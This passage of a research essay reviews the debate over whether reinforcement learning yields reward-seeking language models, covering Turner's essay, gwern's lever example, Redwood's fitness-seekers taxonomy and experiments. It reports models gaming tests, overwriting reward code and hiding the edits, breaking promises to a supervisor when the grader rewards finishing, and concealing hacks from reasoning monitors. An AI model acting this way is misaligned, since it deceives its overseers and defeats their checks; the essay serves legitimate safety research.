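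A capable agent might even avoid trying it, like the trash robot that leaves the button alone. In a similar example from the thread, Turner's agent wants raspberries and stays out of a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 times as much reward, so that it won't start wanting blueberries. Byrnes found this plausible and compared it to his own avoidance of addictive drugs. A critic replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would seek it. But that assumes the agent already chooses plans by how much reward they will bring, which is the question in dispute. A better objection is that engineers usually choose a language model's training tasks, so the model may have little control over them.

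Evolution shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. Christiano doesn't think it does, and he said himself that his argument isn't a theorem. He added that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Another weakness of the comparison is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could turn into a goal, whereas, as Turner now accepts, a language model knows about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

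Christiano also asked how GPT-3 ever started to think about the meanings of words if training strengthens only the thoughts a network already has. Turner later said objections like this one had led him to correct the essay in November 2022.

On the whole, selection is evidence for reward-seeking, as Christiano argues, but Turner is right that it isn't enough to establish it. A capable model will probably learn to exploit its grader's ordinary mistakes. It is much less certain that the model would also choose reward over the task in situations unlike its training, as it would have to do to count as a reward optimizer under Turner's definition.

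### A challenge to predict something

A commenter on "Four usages", writing from ARC's standpoint, defended talk of low loss on practical grounds, arguing that if bad behaviour gets a high loss, gradient descent will eventually correct it. Designers can then concentrate on cases where optimization fails, or where the damage comes before the correction. The commenter thought Turner's approach was also worth pursuing, but wanted it to yield better predictions about real systems such as language models.

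Turner asked what his predictions would have to beat. The commenter offered a rule of thumb for GPT-3, which is to estimate what the model knows and how well it can reason, then work out its best guess at the next word if the text came from the training data. For example, if a prompt is full of spelling mistakes, the rule implies that even a model that can spell will make more of them. The commenter thought this rule would do very well in a contest for short advice on predicting GPT-3.

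The challenge was fair, because Turner's essays contain nothing so specific about language models. His group later made successful predictions about a maze-solving network, but it was a single small network that had not been trained on text.

The commenter also pointed out that the physical loss, meaning how the loss runs on a machine, matters most when the loss depends on the consequences of the model's actions. A model that learns by imitating fixed examples can't lower its loss by tampering with the computer, so gradient descent won't select for tampering. The commenter added that ARC has less at stake in the dispute because it wants safety methods that work in either case. ARC thinks training could plausibly produce either a system that reasons explicitly about getting a low loss or one that doesn't pursue goals at all.

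### A learner inside the policy

The pseudonymous writer gwern thinks Turner's essay has done harm. Gwern objects that it applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of algorithms, which leaves out both people and language models, and that readers think it shows much more than that. "Obsolete" is too strong, since engineers still train language models with relatives of REINFORCE. But gwern argues more convincingly, in the 2024 forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that even an algorithm of the kind Turner discusses can produce a policy that pursues reward.

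Gwern's example has two levers, only one of which is worth pulling. A simple network with no inputs learns through REINFORCE to pull the left one. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until it has had a lot more training. This network fits Turner's description. A second network has a memory and sees the rewards it has received. It is trained in the same way, but the levers are swapped from time to time. If they are swapped again after training, with the network's parameters frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other.

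The agent behaves as though it were weighing evidence. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the bad one 25%, and the odds that they have recently been swapped start at 1 to 100. If the agent keeps pulling the lever that had been good, each pull without a reward is three times as likely if there has been a swap. After four such pulls in a row, the odds of a swap are 81 to 100. After five they are 243 to 100, so it makes sense to change levers.

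REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but it has trained a network that acts as if it had one. So you can't infer from a policy's training method whether it will pursue reward. Gwern and Turner both use evolution as an example, but to make different points. Gwern's is that evolution can't plan, yet it produced people who can plan how to win at Go.

The example still doesn't produce a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Getting a payout from the lever is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. The same problem affects an argument between Turner and gwern about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games by searching through possible moves. Gwern says that such a program optimizes reward. He notes that Go programs of this type will sacrifice territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning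 and not on the margin. Turner replies that AlphaZero's search relies on a learned judgment of positions, which need not aim at the reward signal. Gwern's example shows that these programs put winning above territory, but it can't show that they put the reward signal above winning.

Another contributor to *when is reward ever the optimization target* gives a clearer case, best-of-n sampling. A program gets several answers from a language model, scores them with a second model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The system as a whole is optimizing that score, whether or not the language model inside it is optimizing for it.

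### Several ways to want reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, from December 2025, combines ideas from both Christiano and Turner. It holds that training gives more influence to the patterns of thought that cause rewarded behaviour, but that many different motives can cause the same behaviour. Which motives an AI ends up with also depends on factors such as how simple they are and what the AI learned in pretraining.

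In *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in January 2026, Mallen describes three families of motives that could lead an AI to perform as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want to influence how the AI behaves after developers deploy it, or want something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as reward. Schemers want that influence as a means to a further goal, such as a world with more paperclips in the long run. The third family is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the right behaviour, like those of the coding agent with ten bad habits.

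Wanting reward is only one way to be a fitness-seeker, and Mallen separates several possibilities:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward with the present one.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about what reinforces its present action. This is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted: *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …
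- A deployment-influence seeker wants to go on influencing the AI's behaviour, even if that costs it reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.1 two steps later in the same episode. The episode-seeker waits for the 1.1. The action-seeker values the later reward at 0.81 × 1.1, or about 0.89, and takes the 1. The influence-seeker would turn down both if accepting either would lead developers to withdraw the model.

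Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Redwood Research points out that the episode-seeker and the action-seeker then behave identically, as Turner's two digit readers do until they encounter the command that fixes the loss register. "Reward" also needs a precise definition, because the number that updates the network can differ from the number in the log. An agent that wants the number used in the update would overwrite it even if the log still recorded a failure. Turner asked for this kind of precision about agents that want low loss. Mallen doesn't expect real systems to have any of these motives in a pure form.

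## What experiments show about models that pursue reward

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether he had been wrong, because language models trained with reinforcement learning often cheated on their tasks. Researchers called this "reward hacking", which sounds like what he had said wouldn't happen. He replied in December that the phrase has covered two different behaviours since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016.

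People use "reward hacking" for two different behaviors. One is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the right answers to a set of tests instead of writing the function a user asked for. The other is reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest number the computer can store. Turner's 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and he said that almost everything people had observed since was specification gaming. Because of the shared name, he had nearly confused the two himself, and had drafted a post admitting that part of his prediction had failed before he remembered what he had predicted.

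Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model is pursuing reward. A model that hardcodes answers, for example, may be pursuing reward or only trying to make the tests pass. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, doesn't settle the question either. Turner gives four explanations for a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk about reward in its training text, pursuing reward as a means to some other goal, or valuing reward for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last of these in his essay.

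### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner forecast that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer. The forecast fails if someone publishes a credible result about a trained system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes reward over the task more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of situation.
- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
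- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, such as by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

His second forecast is about what causes the behaviour. It fails only if the first forecast fails and there is also evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stereotypes about AI. Researchers could get such evidence by reproducing the behaviour in a model that has never read anything about AI.

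The third condition makes the first forecast more likely to come true than it looks. Turner himself says that reward optimization includes choosing actions because they bring the most reward, even without tampering. An agent could always choose actions this way and never touch the code that calculates its reward, perhaps because it never gets the chance. Christiano would see such an agent as confirming his view, but the forecast would still count in Turner's favour.

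Commenters also questioned the distinction between gaming the specification and hacking the reward. One asked which term fits an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another suggested tracing the chain of causes that leads to the reward to find where the AI intervened. This commenter would treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which makes overwriting it what Gao calls input tampering, but agreed that there would be edge cases. The timer case may be one by Turner's own criteria, since he lists manipulating stored values among the ways to influence the reward signal.

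Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters in practice, arguing that the two kinds of AI behave differently only if they get a chance to overwrite the number in memory, and that after deployment there is usually no such number. The reply was that developers who were sure they had a true reward optimizer would worry less about inner alignment and more about securing the reward function, and that future systems may keep learning, and so keep receiving reward, after deployment. The commenter accepted the second point.

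One commenter in the thread took a middle position. They thought OpenAI's reasoning model o3 really does want to "solve the task", but in a sense of "task" that is closer to the reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the tests counts as solving it. They doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. This view seems to me to describe the evidence better than either "reward optimizer" or "mere specification gaming".

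### A reward function within reach

Turner's main evidence was an experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained an assistant on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Then, without further training, they put it in a setting where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

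After the whole series, the assistant overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also edited the tests that would have exposed the change. A model that had not gone through the series never overwrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

Turner gives a count of 8 in 33,000 without saying which condition he means. His figure is well below the paper's main count of 45, but close to the number of times the assistant also covered its tracks. On either count, he is right that the model nearly always left the reward alone when it could have changed it. But milder kinds of gaming raised the rate from zero, and the assistant was much weaker than today's models.

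### Two copies of the same model

A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems, did this with OpenAI in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper cites Turner for the point that a policy can earn a lot of reward without any concept of reward, and it doesn't count such policies as reward-seeking.

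To change a model's beliefs, the researchers finetuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that treat the new beliefs as true. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI behaves, so the model has no examples to imitate.

Telling the model only what the grader likes didn't show whether it was pursuing the grader's approval. If a model starts writing list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, after learning that the grader likes them, it may have assumed that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favors comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to them.

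The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else: users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. They finetuned two copies of each model. In one copy's documents the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and in the other's the preferences are swapped. The measure is

grader gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users want not-*f*) − *R*(grader wants not-*f*, users want *f*)

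where *R* is the share of answers with feature *f*, here comprehensions. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. When averaging over many tasks, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because a feature that already appears in 95% of answers has little room to rise.

They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and three neutral style features, grew as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more obedient to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and patchy on the other two.

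The most striking result concerns honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needs a restricted tool, and to get access it has to promise a supervisor that it won't use that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. This is how often each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
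|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which an honest refusal would fail, and it broke the promise.

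Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, which had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the hacking less thoroughly. The documents never mention editing tests, so learning only to edit tests would not explain the change in coding style. This is some evidence against the view that the hackers had learned only a set of separate exploits.

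### How far to trust the gap

The researchers checked their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It did worse elsewhere with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means that the validation was weakest on whether the method can tell a model that pleases the grader from one that pleases users.

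The researchers also tried a simpler method, stating everyone's preferences in the prompt. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints still favoured the grader, but the margins didn't consistently grow with training. This is probably because models notice the conflict, suspect a test and start reasoning about what the tester wants. With one placement of the instructions, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. After they added one odd line to the prompt, the figures became −5 and −9.

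One problem with finetuning is that it produces a new model, which the researchers didn't broadly check for other changes. Most of the tasks were also short, and the upward trend comes from a single training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's summary for OpenAI's blog, cites Anthropic's related finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its training environment was exploitable, and that this could affect its behaviour. The paper adds that the model's training reward fell when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader. Christiano's selection argument would predict this drop.

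None of this shows why a model wants to please the grader. The definition is meant to cover both a model that values approval for itself and one that wants approval so that developers won't modify it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* led to an argument about this question. In the experiment, the model receives an instruction to output a number and a hint that a different kind of number earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It followed the hint even when it was written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It didn't exploit the hint when the field was called "loss" or "cost" instead of "reward", so it seems to have understood whether the field's value should be high or low.

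One commenter thought that only a model seeking reward in the current episode would cheat so openly, because a schemer would avoid giving itself away. A researcher involved in the work replied that nobody could tell whether the model was a schemer. The model often convinced itself that it wouldn't be caught, or that the threat of human review was a bluff. A schemer might also reason, correctly, that developers rarely do much retraining over a trick like this. Apollo has since suggested that it could help to change the model's beliefs about whether the grader has any power over its long-term goals, and see whether the model still tries to please the grader.

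By Turner's criteria, the o3 results don't refute him, though they come closer than Denison's did. The checkpoints came from standard reinforcement learning, and half of the promise test offers something like the choice he describes. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time and left the task undone. But an honest model would do that too, and two tests of honesty don't cover "many kinds of situation".

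The o3 checkpoints also tried to satisfy the grader in these tests without trying to alter the reward signal. Redwood's models did edit the files that decided their reward, and whether that counts as altering the signal depends on the same question as the timer. I still think the o3 study counts against Turner's broader expectation. Training made a model more inclined to satisfy its grader against its developers' wishes, which gives developers reason to worry whether or not the model would ever overwrite a reward value in memory.

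### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed that training only on good outcomes can still teach a model to cheat. Even a grader that never makes mistakes may therefore not prevent cheating, although under the selection argument, a reward-seeker has no advantage when only good behaviour earns reward.

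In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that included an incorrect test, along with a prompt that encouraged hacking, which here meant writing a special case just to pass the incorrect test. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest solutions, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on those examples without the prompt that encouraged hacking, and it became more likely to hack.

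The chains of thought suggest why. According to figures Azarbal posted in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of them mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified the incorrect test. The final answers were honest, but training on the whole text also reinforced thinking about the tests. The effect depended on how much a model hacked before training. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot. All three models still hacked more after this training than after standard training. One commenter objected to part of this comparison because standard training had kept the prompt and so may mainly have taught the models to follow it.

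Turner called the result a win for his view that reward reinforces the thinking behind an action as well as the action itself. Others replied that researchers had worried about good behaviour for bad reasons long before 2022, as Hubinger had in his work on deception. A more interesting objection was that the experiment tests a weaker claim than Turner's. Training on a text that contains a line of reasoning will obviously make the model more likely to write that reasoning. Turner's claim was about computations inside the network, and an update could make the same words more likely by strengthening a different computation. He had corrected his essay on much the same point in November 2022.

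The experiment also used no reward number, only finetuning on selected examples, and the hacking was specification gaming. A commenter proposed training on the answers without the reasoning and guessed that most of the increase would disappear. Azarbal agreed that this was worth trying. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on a perfect grader, because a grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish an honest solution from one reached after considering a hack.

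The obvious fix is to grade the reasoning as well, which Google did by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report, which come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features that Google associates with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

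If hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone checking for hacks by reading the model's reasoning at the end would have missed more than a third of them. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.
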